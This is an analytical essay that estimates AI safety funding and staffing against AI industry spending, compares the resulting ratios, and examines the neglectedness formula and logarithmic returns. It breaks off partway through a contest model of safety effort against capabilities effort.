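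The figure also may not apply to the whole industry. It covers one week at one company, and a large training run that week could have changed it considerably. Anthropic presents itself as unusually focused on safety, so its competitors may well devote a smaller share. The figure is self-reported, though Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor such measurements.

The 6% is a share of the company's research computing, not of its total computing power. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives an example of a company that uses 66% of its computing power for capabilities research. If safety took 6% of that company's research computing and capabilities took the rest, safety would get about 4% of the company's total.

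Dean and Larsen want companies to log all their computing work, with details such as its purpose, the model involved and the type of chip, and then publish how much goes to capabilities. They want to use this to verify an agreed slowdown in AI development, but such an agreement would give companies a reason to mislabel capabilities work. They think their basic method could not cope with this, but that extra auditing could limit the error to about 6%. If they mean six percentage points, the error could be larger than the safety share in the example above.

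*OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports the extra computing power used by monitoring that OpenAI introduced in August 2026. This figure is easy to confuse with OpenAI's old promise. Monitoring helps to prevent harm, so a broad measure of safety spending should include it. But the computing power it needs is ongoing and grows with the amount of AI activity to be watched, and a company could use a lot of it for monitoring without doing any new safety research.

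| Measure | Date | Value | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical safety staff worldwide | September 2025 | About 600 FTE | Too low: misses company staff and academics |
| Non-technical safety staff worldwide | September 2025 | About 500 FTE | Probably too low, though some entries are too high |
| Safety staff at four AI companies (Olson) | March 2026 | 373 of more than 11,000 (3.4%) | Too low on its own broad definition; unclear on a narrow one |
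| Safety share of AI articles (ETO) | 2018–2023 | About 2% | Too high for work on severe harm |
| Same share, worked out from newer ETO data | 2019–2024 | Just under 3% | Too high for work on severe harm |
| Safety share of papers at three conferences | 2026 | 8.3% | Too high for AI research as a whole |
| OpenAI's promised computing power for alignment | 2023 | 20% of what it had secured, over four years | Too high: a promise, and the team closed within a year |
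| Safety share of Anthropic's research computing (Soni) | One week in July 2026 | About 6% | Too low for Anthropic; probably too high for the industry |
| Added computing cost of OpenAI's monitoring (Constantin) | August 2026 | About 20% | Too high as a measure of research |

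## Which AI spending to compare it with

The AI side of the spending ratio varies even more than the safety side. It can be what the largest technology companies spend on buildings and equipment, what investors put into private AI companies, or what the leading developers spend on research. Some people compare numbers of researchers instead. Depending on the choice, the ratio for 2025 or 2026 can be as low as 10 to 1 or higher than 1,000 to 1.

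### Capital expenditure

The largest figures in common use are for capital expenditure, which is spending on lasting assets, here mostly data centres and chips. They usually cover Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet (Google's parent). In February, The Decoder's *Big Tech commits at least $610 billion to AI* (2026) put the four companies' plans for 2026 at $610 billion, up from $360 billion in 2025. A Financial Times count after first-quarter earnings reached about $725 billion, up from $410 billion. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) gives a range of $720–745 billion for July and $720–740 billion for October, when Microsoft cut its forecast because of late deliveries from suppliers. So $725 billion is still about right for 2026, though Fitzgerald thinks the total is likely to reach a trillion dollars in 2027.

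The counts differ partly because they define spending differently. *679 Milliarden Dollar für die KI* (2026) gives $679.2 billion for the same four companies, including only $115.9 billion for Microsoft. Microsoft spent $45.2 billion in the third quarter alone and forecasts $170 billion for the year, so the Microsoft figure accounts for nearly all of the gap between the counts. That figure may leave out long equipment leases, which Fitzgerald includes.

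The total also depends on which companies are counted. Oracle expects to spend $90–95 billion in its 2027 fiscal year, according to International Business Times' *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle* (2026). SpaceX, which now builds data centres as well as rockets, plans to invest $88.1 billion in 2026, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. Adding both brings the total to about $905 billion, though some of SpaceX's investment is presumably in rockets.

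Philanthropic funders expect to give $1.78 billion to AI safety in 2026, so the four companies' capital expenditure is about 400 times as large. The ratio has fallen from about 1,000 to 1 in 2024, when safety funding on a comparable definition was about $246 million and Fitzgerald's figures imply that the four companies spent about $250 billion. Safety funding has grown about sevenfold since then, while Chang (2026) reports in *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny* that capital expenditure has nearly tripled. The real fall in the ratio is probably smaller, because large multi-year grants count in full in the year of the award.

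In 2017 the ratio was higher still, at about 3,800 to 1. The four companies spent around $40 billion, and the safety field expected to spend $10.5 million. Very little of that $40 billion can have paid for anything like today's AI models, since the companies were mostly building warehouses and ordinary data centres. The ratio can therefore be very large even when there is little capabilities work.

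### What the data centres are for

Most of the 2026 money goes to AI, according to a New York Times report cited by International Business Times. But much of it pays for serving customers rather than making models more capable. According to Asianet Newsable's *Big Tech Capex Scorecard*, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in October that inference (running finished models to answer users' requests) brings in well over half of the AI revenue at AWS, the company's cloud business. Inference's share of building costs could be different from its share of revenue. Meta has no public cloud business, but it uses AI to rank posts and target advertisements, and it also develops its own models.

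Some of Amazon's capital expenditure isn't for cloud computing. AWS accounted for $51.1 billion of the company's $78.7 billion in the third quarter, or 65%. (Fitzgerald gives 73%, which doesn't match his dollar figures.) If the share is the same all year, about $77 billion of Amazon's $220 billion falls outside its cloud business.

Spending that serves customers shouldn't all be subtracted, because customers' payments help fund the next round of research and a company can often move chips between serving customers and research. But the whole $725 billion isn't "spending on capabilities" either, since it includes many machines that mostly run existing models.

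Prices affect the ratio too. Meta said earlier in 2026 that an increase in its forecast reflected higher prices for components. When memory chips become more expensive, capital expenditure and the ratio both rise, even if the companies buy no more computing power than planned.

Another mismatch is that safety research needs little construction. A typical safety group spends its money on salaries and rented computing power, most of which it uses up within the year, while a data centre lasts much longer. Comparing the two means comparing the price of a long-lasting asset with one year's running costs.

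Accountants deal with this by spreading the cost of an asset over its useful life, which is called depreciation. In the third quarter, about 65% of Alphabet's spending on technical infrastructure went on servers and networking equipment, which last about six years. The other 35% went on data centres, which last from 7 to 40 years. If all four companies divide their $725 billion this way and their data centres last 20 years, the equipment costs about $79 billion a year and the data centres about $13 billion. Assets bought in 2024 and 2025 add about $83 billion on the same assumptions. The yearly cost is then about $175 billion, before electricity and staff, and the ratio is about 100 to 1 instead of 400 to 1.

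Capital expenditure also includes some safety spending. When a safety researcher at Google runs an experiment on the company's own chips, the chips are counted in Alphabet's capital expenditure but not in any total for safety spending. If just 1% of the capacity that the four companies buy in 2026 runs safety experiments and monitoring, that capacity will have cost $7.25 billion, or about four times all the philanthropic grants expected for the year. Spread over the life of the equipment, that is about $0.9 billion a year, still half as much as the grants.

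### Money raised by private companies

Stanford University's AI Index 2026 puts private investment in American AI at $285.9 billion in 2025. Philanthropic safety grants that year came to $541 million, so the ratio is about 530 to 1. A worldwide ratio would be higher, because the investment figure covers only the United States while the grants went to organisations in several countries.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, publishes another series. Our World in Data's *External funding for privately held AI companies* (2026) explains that the series covers venture capital, private equity, and mergers and acquisitions. It excludes publicly traded companies, as well as companies' internal research budgets, capital spending and government funding. Most of what Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spend on AI therefore doesn't appear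 in it. A few very large deals can change the total a lot from one year to the next. Anyone who uses the series for a ratio has to adjust for inflation, because it is in 2021 dollars and safety totals are normally in current dollars.

Even with perfect data, money raised is a poor guide to money spent. A start-up that raises $30 billion in December adds $30 billion to that year's investment but will spend nearly all of it in later years. Acquisitions are an even poorer guide, since the buyer's money goes to the previous shareholders and may not fund any research.

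Adding private investment to capital expenditure is also a mistake, because it can count the same money twice. The Decoder describes how large technology companies invest billions in start-ups such as OpenAI, which then spend the money on cloud services from the same companies. Suppose a cloud company invests $10 billion in a start-up, the start-up spends it on renting computing power from that company, and the company uses the rent to build a data centre. Adding the investment to the construction cost gives $20 billion, although the data centre cost only $10 billion.

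### Research budgets and researchers

Research spending at the leading AI companies would be the best match for safety spending, because both pay for people and experiments, but it is the hardest to find. Alphabet publishes a research and development figure, but it covers the whole company, including phones and self-driving cars. OpenAI and Anthropic don't regularly publish full accounts.

Longterm Wiki's *Safety Research & Resources* (2026), a page on a reference site about AI risk, has the closest thing to a published total. It puts company spending on building artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work, at more than $100 billion. The page doesn't explain how much of this is research, so it's best to treat $100 billion as a round assumption. The ratio of that spending to the $1.78 billion of safety grants is 56 to 1. If the true spending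 is half or double $100 billion, the ratio is 28 or 112 to 1.

Dollar figures are lacking, but Anthropic has measured how it uses its own computing power. In the sample week in July 2026, about 6% of its research computing went to safety, so the other 94% was about 16 times as much. Both amounts are computing power used by the same company in the same week.

Counting people gives the lowest ratios. If 10,000 researchers work on frontier capabilities and 1,000 on safety, the ratio is 10 to 1. The 10,000 is a guess, but a reasonable one, because the four companies in Olson's count have a little over 11,000 employees. Many of those employees aren't researchers, but plenty of capabilities researchers work elsewhere, for instance at Meta or in China.

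Longterm Wiki gives a much higher ratio of 50 or 100 capabilities researchers for each safety researcher. It counts about 1,100 people in safety, which implies 55,000 to 110,000 in capabilities, or at least five times the entire staff of the four companies. A count that high would have to include much of the wider AI industry and academia. Lists of safety organisations tend to miss safety researchers in those places, so the ratio probably counts capabilities researchers more broadly than safety researchers.

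### The ratios side by side

The table uses three versions of the safety total. The narrow one counts half of a year's philanthropic grants, on the assumption that the rest pays for later work. The main one counts all of them. The wide one adds $85 million for government institutes and a guess of $500 million for company safety teams. The narrow, main and wide totals are $0.27 billion, $0.54 billion and $1.13 billion for 2025, and $0.89 billion, $1.78 billion and $2.37 billion for 2026. For the number of people, the narrow figure is the 600 technical researchers in the September 2025 count, the main figure is 1,000, and the wide figure is 1,400, which allows for more company staff.

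| AI side | Amount | Ratio to narrow safety figure | Ratio to main figure | Ratio to wide figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US private investment, 2025 | $286B | 1,060 | 530 | 250 |
| Capital expenditure of four companies, 2025 | $410B | 1,500 | 760 | 360 |
| Capital expenditure of four companies, 2026 | $725B | 810 | 410 | 310 |
| The same, plus Oracle and SpaceX | $905B | 1,000 | 510 | 380 |
| Yearly depreciation on four companies' purchases since 2024 | $175B | 200 | 98 | 74 |
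| Research at leading AI companies, 2026 (assumed) | $100B | 110 | 56 | 42 |
| Frontier capabilities researchers (assumed) | 10,000 people | 17 | 10 | 7 |

Globaia's *Interactive Artificial Intelligence Observatory* puts the ratio between 200 to 1 and 1,200 to 1, depending on how you count. That range fits the rows for capital expenditure and private investment fairly well, but the ratios for research spending and researchers are much lower. The choice of AI figure affects the ratio more than the choice of safety figure. In 2026, switching from the narrow safety total to the wide one cuts the ratio by a factor of less than three, while switching from capital expenditure to assumed research spending cuts it by a factor of seven.

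### "10,000 to 1"

None of these ratios is close to 10,000 to 1, a figure often cited in discussions of AI safety. Longterm Wiki attributes it to Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook. The attribution is second-hand, and it's unclear who first used the figure.

Longterm Wiki's ratio of 10,000 to 1 is inconsistent with the other numbers on the same page. The page puts total safety funding at $150–400 million a year and company spending at more than $100 billion. Dividing $100 billion by those amounts gives a ratio of between 250 and about 670 to 1. To reach 10,000 to 1, companies would have to spend between $1.5 trillion and $4 trillion a year.

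The 10,000 ratio probably comes from a much smaller estimate of safety spending. Longterm Wiki also compares the $100 billion with about $10 million a year of philanthropic safety research, which gives a ratio of 10,000. But $10 million is far too low for philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving says it alone committed $168 million in 2024.

The 10,000 to 1 ratio would be roughly right even now if it covered only government safety funding. The British, American, Canadian and Australian institutes have about $85 million a year between them, and $725 billion is about 8,500 times that. For all safety funding, the ratio is 15 to 40 times too high, based on Longterm Wiki's own numbers.

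Russell gave other figures in an interview with Bello (2024), *Paris AI Safety Breakfast #1*. He said that by some estimates AI spending would have "added up to $500 billion" by the end of that year. This is a running total, so dividing it by one year's safety budget would be a mistake. Using the comparable safety total of $246 million for 2024, it would give about 2,000 to 1. Later he said companies were planning to spend $400 billion over the next two years, or $200 billion a year, which gives about 800 to 1.

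### Choosing a comparison

Capital expenditure can be the right figure for a question about public policy, because it indicates how much money the industry can raise and how small a share of it would change the size of the safety field. One per cent of $725 billion is about four times what philanthropists expect to give to safety in 2026. The wide safety total is the fairer comparison, since a government would care about all safety work, whoever pays for it.

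The share of a company's own resources that goes to safety is a better measure of how seriously it takes safety. Examples are Anthropic's figure of 16 to 1 for research computing and Olson's count, across four companies, of about 28 other employees for each person working on safety. These figures have their own problems, but they avoid comparing salaries with the cost of infrastructure such as power stations.

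To tell whether safety research is keeping up with capabilities research, we need figures for research spending or numbers of researchers, preferably over several years. *The AI Belief-Consistency Letter*, a forum post, argues that if alignment and capabilities are in a race, relative funding matters, and doubling alignment funding should have a similar effect to halving capabilities funding. The post acknowledges that capabilities may depend more on money than alignment does. Even if the argument is right, it applies only to spending that speeds up the next model, so the comparison should exclude spending such as Amazon's on new warehouses.

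The evidence on growth is also mixed. Longterm Wiki says the gap is widening because the safety field is growing by 21–24% a year and capabilities research by 30–40%. But its own headcounts for safety rise from about 400 in 2022 to about 1,100 in 2025, or 40% a year, which kept pace with capabilities research over the whole period. Growth slowed to 22% in the last of those years, so safety may have started to fall behind.

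Total spending on AI safety is the most useful number for a donor or someone choosing a job, because neglectedness depends only on the resources the field already has.

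## How a small field is supposed to make extra work valuable

80,000 Hours uses a short formula to get from the size of a field to the value of the next dollar. The formula splits the good that an extra dollar does into three fractions:

good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ share of the problem solved) × (share of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources) × (percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

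The first fraction is scale, the second is tractability and the third is neglectedness. The share of the problem solved and the percentage increase in resources each appear once on the top and once on the bottom, so they cancel. That leaves the good done per extra dollar, which is what a donor wants to know. The formula is therefore correct for any problem, but it's useful only if the three parts are easier to estimate than the whole.

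Neglectedness is the easiest factor to calculate, because if a field already has R dollars, one more dollar increases its resources by a fraction 1/R. An extra $1 million is a 0.9% increase for a field with $111 million, but 0.06% for a field with $1.78 billion.

Tractability takes more judgement. The organisation used to score it qualitatively, so the scores could not be multiplied. *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* announced the current definition, which is based on doubling the field's resources. Doubling might remove 10% to 100% of the damage where progress is easy, but solve only another 1% of the problem where progress is slow.

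Suppose that solving some problem would save 10 million lives, that doubling the effort would solve 1% of it, and that the field spends $1 billion a year. An extra $1 million is a 0.1% increase, so it solves about 0.001% of the problem and saves about 100 lives. If the field spent only $100 million, the same donation would be a 1% increase and would save about 1,000 lives. But the second estimate is right only if doubling the smaller field's effort would also solve 1% of the problem, and we can't work that out from the formula.

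### The logarithmic case

The usual fix is to assume logarithmic returns, meaning that every doubling of resources brings the same amount of progress. Progress is then s·ln(R) plus a constant, where ln is the natural logarithm, R is the field's resources and s measures how tractable the problem is. The next dollar adds about s/R, the slope of that curve. If two problems are equally tractable, the field with ten times the money gets a tenth as much progress from each extra dollar.

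Each doubling adds s·ln(2), or about 0.69s. In the example above, where doubling solves 1% of the problem, s is about 0.0144, and the extra $1 million saves about 144 lives, compared with 100 under the shortcut. The shortcut gives a lower figure because it treats every dollar of the doubling as equally useful, when the first dollars achieve more than the last.

AI investment doesn't appear in s/R, so it matters only if it changes the scale of the problem or the value of s, as it does in models where safety has to keep pace with capabilities.

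80,000 Hours uses this rule in a footnote in its 2026 guide to calculate that AI risk has a hundredfold advantage over global health because it has 1% of the resources. If global health has 100 units of money and AI risk has one, the next dollar is worth s/100 in global health and s/1 in AI risk. The calculation requires scale and s to be the same for both problems. If doubling the effort solved only a tenth as much of the AI problem, the advantage would be tenfold.

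The 1% figure also depends on the year. 80,000 Hours gives a round figure of $300 billion a year for global health. The $111 million counted for AI safety in 2024 is 0.04% of that, while the $1.78 billion expected for 2026 is 0.6%. By the footnote's method, two years of fundraising would cut the advantage from about 2,700 to about 170, still more than the footnote's hundred.

### Why returns might be logarithmic

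*The law of logarithmic returns* (Cotton-Barratt 2015, Future of Humanity Institute, Oxford) predicts logarithmic returns in any area made up of many different one-off problems. Cotton-Barratt was thinking mainly of research fields, but also of work such as lobbying for a set of related policies. He calls it a law only in the sense that Moore's law is one, meaning that it is a good first approximation.

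Cotton-Barratt starts with a list of problems, each with a cost and a benefit. He assumes that the costs spread fairly evenly over several powers of ten, that harder problems are neither more nor less valuable on average, and that no single discovery dwarfs the rest. For example, a field might have ten problems that cost $1 million each, ten that cost $10 million each and ten that cost $100 million each, all equally worth solving. Solving the cheapest ten costs $10 million. The next ten bring the total to $110 million, and the last ten bring it to $1.11 billion. Each time total spending rises about tenfold, the field solves another ten problems.

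The result holds approximately whether researchers start with the easiest problems or with those that offer the most benefit per unit of resources. If they know nothing and work on everything at once, returns fall more slowly. In one of his spreadsheet models, there are 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the one before. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 units of resources cuts the marginal value by a factor of 1.4, whereas the logarithmic rule predicts 2. With 200 problems, the factor is 1.9. He doubts that this exception matters much in practice, because it comes from the list of problems running out, and researchers in real fields tend to find more questions.

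The evidence for logarithmic returns is suggestive. If a field's resources grow exponentially and its returns are logarithmic, its output should grow in a straight line. Cotton-Barratt cites the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, who found in 1978 that the number of first-rate scientific discoveries rose steadily while the resources behind them rose exponentially. American drug approvals show the same pattern, although it has other possible explanations, such as stricter regulation.

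The law is least reliable at the beginning and end of a field. Cotton-Barratt mentions a study by Roland Wagner-Döbler that compared the number of first-rate contributors in a field with the total number of contributors. It found a logarithmic relationship in mature fields but a square-root relationship in young ones. Counting eminent people is a rough way to measure progress, as Cotton-Barratt acknowledges, but the difference could matter for AI safety. If progress grows with the square root of R, marginal value is inversely proportional to the square root of R. Marginal value would then fall by 90% when a field gets 100 times as much money, compared with 99% under the logarithmic rule.

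### From $111 million to $1.8 billion

The rule that makes a small field attractive also makes a field less attractive as it grows. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* gives a total of $111 million for 2024, and the total expected for 2026 is 16 times as large. If returns are logarithmic and everything else is fixed, a dollar given in 2026 would do a sixteenth as much good as one given in 2024.

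A sixteenfold increase is four doublings, so the field should have made four equal steps of progress. The first step cost an extra $111 million a year, and a fifth would cost an extra $1.78 billion a year.

More recent figures hardly change this. The 2026 entries in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), as updated on 1 November, add up to about $1.85 billion. Longview now expects to give $200 million, down from $350 million. A new entry of $100 million for the Astralis Foundation, which pools money from donors in several countries, makes up much of the difference, and several smaller funders expect to give more than before.

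Sixteenfold is too high, though, because the two totals cover different things. On a comparable definition, the 2024 total was about $246 million, which makes the increase about sevenfold. Even that may be slightly too high, because Manifund describes Coefficient Giving's $1 billion as money for catastrophic risks, which also include engineered pandemics.

R can be measured as annual spending or as all spending so far. 80,000 Hours scores annual spending, while Cotton-Barratt's models use the total invested since the field began. The choice makes no difference when a field grows at a steady exponential rate, because both measures then grow at the same rate, but AI safety funding has jumped. If the field had spent $600 million by the end of 2024 (an assumption, since nobody has a complete record), adding $541 million for 2025 and $1.78 billion for 2026 brings the total to $2.9 billion, about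 five times the end-2024 total. The running total is probably the better measure for research, because its results last. Annual spending makes more sense for work that has to continue, such as monitoring or lobbying.

| Measure of growth | Increase in resources | Fall in marginal value with logarithmic returns | Fall with square-root returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual totals as published, 2024 to 2026 | 16-fold | 16-fold | 4-fold |
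| Annual totals on a comparable definition | 7-fold | 7-fold | 2.7-fold |
| All spending so far (assumes $600 million by the end of 2024) | 5-fold | 5-fold | 2.2-fold |

The table holds scale and tractability fixed, but both may have changed since 2024. For someone who put the chance of catastrophe at 10% in 2024, a higher estimate of the risk couldn't offset a sixteenfold fall, because the chance would have to rise to 160%. To offset a sevenfold fall, it would have to rise to 70%. A large rise in tractability is easier to imagine, since researchers now have much more capable models to study.

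80,000 Hours scores problems on a scale where two points mean a factor of ten. On that scale, the neglectedness of AI safety fell from 5.9 to 3.5 between the two published totals. This drop of 2.4 points deserves more confidence than a gap of the same size between two different problems, such as AI safety and nuclear security. 80,000 Hours treats a difference of three points or less between two problems as a close call, but most of the uncertainty in such comparisons comes from the problems' scale and tractability. Comparing one problem with itself two years earlier removes much of that uncertainty.

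The argument so far concerns an extra dollar, and the answer may be different for an extra worker. In a comment on *Against neglectedness*, a critical essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader proposed measuring a field's effective resources as the square root of money times the square root of people. If returns to those resources are logarithmic, the value of an extra worker depends only on the number of workers, and the value of an extra dollar only on the number of dollars. The safety workforce grew from roughly 900 people in 2024 to perhaps 1,400 in 2026, so an extra worker in 2026 would be worth about a third less than in 2024, even though an extra dollar had lost most of its value. The reader thought that new money could even make an extra worker more valuable, which is possible if returns diminish more slowly than the logarithmic rule implies.

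### Returns that rise at first

Some problems bring no benefit until they are completely solved. *Against neglectedness* gives the examples of eliminating an infectious disease, inventing a vaccine and making AI safe, if the slightest error would still be fatal. If such a problem takes a fixed amount of work, every hour contributes equally to the result, no matter how many hours other people have already put in.

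A 2017 comment on *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* describes a case like this, a drug that costs $1 billion to create. Doubling a $10 million fund pays for another 1% of the drug, while doubling a $100 million fund pays for another 10%. With the larger fund, tractability is ten times higher and neglectedness is ten times lower, so the two changes cancel and each extra dollar still pays for a billionth of the drug. The three-part formula gives the right answer, but the logarithmic rule would wrongly imply that the marginal value had fallen by 90%.

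The example depends on knowing the price. Suppose instead that the drug might cost anywhere from $1 million to $1 billion, and that each tenfold range of prices is equally likely. Raising spending from $1 million to $10 million then adds a one-in-three chance of success, and so does raising it from $10 million to $100 million. Cotton-Barratt argues that expected returns are often roughly logarithmic for a single problem of unknown difficulty, even if success is all or nothing. Nobody knows what it would cost to make advanced AI safe, so the logarithmic rule is a reasonable default. But anyone with good evidence that nothing under $10 billion could work should expect early spending to achieve little, except by attracting more funding.

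Returns can also rise because early work makes later work easier. *Against neglectedness* points out that a field may need a lot of groundwork before anyone can tell which projects are easy. New organisations may also have to play safe until they have a track record, and only then can they try riskier projects with more to gain. 80,000 Hours accepts that returns may rise within an organisation, and possibly within a field at very small scales. It still thinks diminishing returns are the norm, partly because the first people to work on a problem find out whether it is solvable, which is valuable in itself.

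A field with $1.8 billion a year is well past very small scales. The objection has more force against the newest branches of beneficial AI work, such as the treatment of digital minds, where only a handful of people work. The formula is also least reliable for these branches, because 1/R grows without limit as R approaches zero. *Against neglectedness* makes the related complaint that the tractability of a problem nobody has worked on is undefined, since any increase from zero is infinite in percentage terms. 80,000 Hours avoids absurd answers by assuming that every problem gets at least $1 million a year unless a thorough search has shown otherwise, but this makes the score of a tiny field depend on a convention.

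### Problems that are neglected because they are hard

The formula gives a low score to a problem that other people avoid because they see no way forward. The problem's tractability is close to zero, so the product of the three factors is small. People make mistakes when they cite only neglectedness and leave out the other two factors.

The 2026 guide from 80,000 Hours says that the biggest and most neglected problems tend to be somewhat less solvable. This narrows the differences between problems. If size, neglectedness and solvability could each vary independently by a factor of 100, some problems would be a million times as pressing as others. Extreme estimates also tend to be partly the result of error, so a problem that scores very high is probably less exceptional than it looks. In its framework article, 80,000 Hours says that its own scores make some problems 10,000 times as pressing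 as others, but that it doesn't believe the differences are that large.

*Against neglectedness* argues, by contrast, that crowded problems tend to be those with a great deal left to do, because a small problem with many people working on it is soon solved. Building a robust system of global governance takes far more work than eliminating schistosomiasis (a disease caused by parasitic worms), so returns to work on governance should diminish more slowly. The essay criticises people who dismiss climate change just by saying that it isn't very neglected, and argues that no entrepreneur would avoid an industry because money had poured into it. The comparison with business is weak, because entrepreneurs do worry about competitors, and although investment can show them that customers exist, there are better ways to find out whether people need help than counting donations. But the complaint about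 climate change is fair, because we can learn little about a problem from its large budget until we know how much work remains.

It matters why the AI safety field was small. 80,000 Hours suggests asking whether markets, governments or other altruists could be expected to solve a problem. It also argues that someone who cares about a group ten times as much as the average person should expect to find opportunities that are ten times as good by their own standards, because everyone else will have passed them up. It applies this argument to future generations, whose interests it thinks society badly undervalues. A reader who doesn't share that view has less reason to think the neglect of AI safety was a mistake.

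The recent growth in funding is weak evidence that the problem is tractable, because much of the new money comes from people who already believed it was. The July 2026 edition of the *AI safety funder bulletin* observed that, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, the big funders had been in the field for a long time. By November the list had two new entries, Astralis and a fund backed by the German investor Jan Beckers, but together they account for only about 6% of the giving that Manifund expects for 2026.

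### Where a problem begins and ends

80,000 Hours concedes that narrow problems tend to score better than broad ones. Malaria looks more pressing than global health because it is an especially promising part of global health, so someone who wanted a particular answer could get it by choosing how broadly to define each problem.

With logarithmic returns, however, defining a problem more narrowly doesn't change the value of an extra dollar, as long as the analyst adjusts both the budget and the scale. If a problem that gets $1 billion a year is split into ten equal parts, each part gets $100 million. Each is ten times as neglected as the whole but has a tenth of the scale, so an extra dollar is worth the same. An analyst who uses the budget of one part but the scale of the whole problem will overestimate that value.

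Dividing a field into unequal parts, however, can reveal a real difference between them. In a report commissioned by the think tank Rethink Priorities, Dickens looked for neglected work within AI safety. One candidate was making AI go well for animals, which gets less than 5% of AI safety resources, according to the report's summary. His simplest argument supposes that even AI that serves human values has a 20% chance of turning out badly for animals. If that makes the animal problem a fifth as large as AI safety as a whole, and the two are equally tractable, an extra dollar does at least four times as much good there. The 20% is only an illustration, and many people would give animals a different weight, but the method is sound because it compares a share of the money with a share of the stakes.

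Dickens also prefers policy advocacy to technical research, mainly because he believes it gets much less funding, though he admits he made no serious attempt to measure the funding for either. He also thinks advocacy is more tractable, because most research would take too long to help if transformative AI is near, and because laws are more likely to succeed than a technical solution. Someone who disagreed with either of these tractability reasons could accept all his figures for neglectedness and still fund research.

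Work that helps with a problem by accident is the hardest to classify as inside or outside a field. For example, biomedical researchers who have never thought about ageing have probably done more to prevent it than the few institutes devoted to it. 80,000 Hours usually leaves this indirect effort out of its neglectedness score and accounts for it under tractability, reasoning that doubling a small direct effort achieves less when others have already tried the promising ideas. In AI, much of the indirect effort comes from companies that want reliable products.

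Counting such work in R would also make the fall in marginal value since 2024 smaller. If company teams, government institutes and ordinary product work contributed the equivalent of $1 billion of safety work in both years, the totals would be $1.25 billion and $2.78 billion, and marginal value would have fallen by a factor of about two instead of seven. AI companies' spending therefore belongs in the formula to the extent that it contributes to safety, and counting it makes the problem look less neglected.

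### Estimating the good directly

*Against neglectedness* makes the basic complaint that the formula is empty. Its middle terms cancel, so multiplying and dividing by the number of dragons in a fantasy series would give an equally valid equation. Only the good done per dollar remains. The essay argues for modelling diminishing returns separately and checking in each field whether returns do diminish. For people choosing a job, it recommends comparing combinations of person and cause instead of causes alone, because personal fit can matter far more than diminishing returns.

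The algebra is right, but the conclusion depends on the logarithmic assumption. Without it, we can't infer the value of the next dollar from a field's budget, because tractability could rise exactly as fast as neglectedness fell, as it does with the $1 billion drug. The assumption is an empirical claim about how fields make progress, and it has some support from theory and from other sciences but very little from AI safety itself.

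The essay also objects that the neglectedness term can be smaller for a larger donation. A gift of $100 to a charity that has received $100,000 is a 0.1% increase, while a gift of $200 to one that has received $1 million is only a 0.02% increase. If returns are logarithmic and the charities are otherwise alike, the term should be smaller for the second gift. That gift is twice as large, but each dollar does a tenth as much good, so the gift does a fifth as much good as the first.

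The formula only restates the good done per dollar. 80,000 Hours considers it sensible to estimate that directly where good data exist, as they do for many health treatments. It uses the three factors for work such as political advocacy and original research, where circumstances keep changing or nobody knows how long a discovery will take. Most AI safety work is of this kind. A direct estimate of how an alignment grant changes the risk of catastrophe would be mostly guesswork, and it isn't obviously better than a guess about tractability combined with a tally of the field's budget.

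Still, the more a donor knows about a particular project, the less the field's total budget matters. *Against neglectedness* argues that even a brief look at a cause is better evidence than its neglectedness, and this seems right for anyone who can read a proposal and ask who else would pay for it. The total is most useful earlier, for deciding which fields to look at. It doesn't help a donor choose between two organisations that do the same kind of safety research, because R is the same for both.

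## When the size of AI investment changes the value of safety work

Under the s/R rule, AI investment matters only if it changes s, the stakes or the time left for the work. Whether it does depends on how safety and capabilities affect each other. Good measurements of these effects are lacking, so most of the answer comes from models with assumed numbers.

### Investment as evidence

Heavy investment is a sign that more powerful AI will arrive sooner. Suppose it raises someone's estimate of the chance of dangerous AI within ten years from 20% to 40%. Safety work that would be ready in time is then worth about twice as much to them. A project that needs fifteen years may be worth less than before, because more of the danger comes before it finishes.

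Money is only one cause of progress, though. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) reports that investment in training the best models was tripling every year, while chips became 1.4 times more cost-effective and training algorithms 2.5 times more efficient. Together, these multiply effective training compute roughly tenfold a year. With flat investment, it would still have grown 3.5-fold. Epoch AI found that its index of AI capabilities began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, around the time companies turned to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Better methods may therefore explain much of that acceleration.

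Total investment also overstates the effort going into frontier AI. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that the leading developers together probably used less than half. These developers' own spending is better evidence of that effort. Anthropic's quarterly expense for computing and infrastructure rose from $1.39 billion to $5.56 billion in the year to mid-2026, according to the company's filing for a stock market listing, cited in Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026).

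Even that money may buy less speed than it seems to. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026), a second paper by the economist Li Gan, models the period between AI that can automate machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, this period lasts 18 months at full speed. Halving the share of computing power that goes to capabilities research lengthens it by only about four months, because Gan assumes that quadrupling research computing doubles the pace and that total computing power keeps growing quickly.

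The evidence here comes from the amount spent on AI, not from its ratio to safety spending, so it would be the same if the safety field were ten times as large. A reader who has a forecast of AI progress has probably already taken this evidence into account.

### A contest between safety and capabilities

The ratio matters directly if safety and capabilities are opponents. A simple way to write this is:

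chance of a good outcome = S/(S + kC)

Here S is safety effort, C is capabilities effort, and k is a weight for how much a unit of capabilities effort counts against a unit of safety effort. The formula is an illustration, and there is no evidence that the real relationship has this shape. Differentiating with respect to S gives the value of the next unit of safety:

[(S + kC) − S]/(S + kC)² = kC/(S + kC)²

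With S fixed at 1, the results are:

| kC | Chance of a good outcome | Value of the next unit of safety |
|---|---|---|
| 1/9 | 90% | 0.09 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 9 | 10% | 0.09 |
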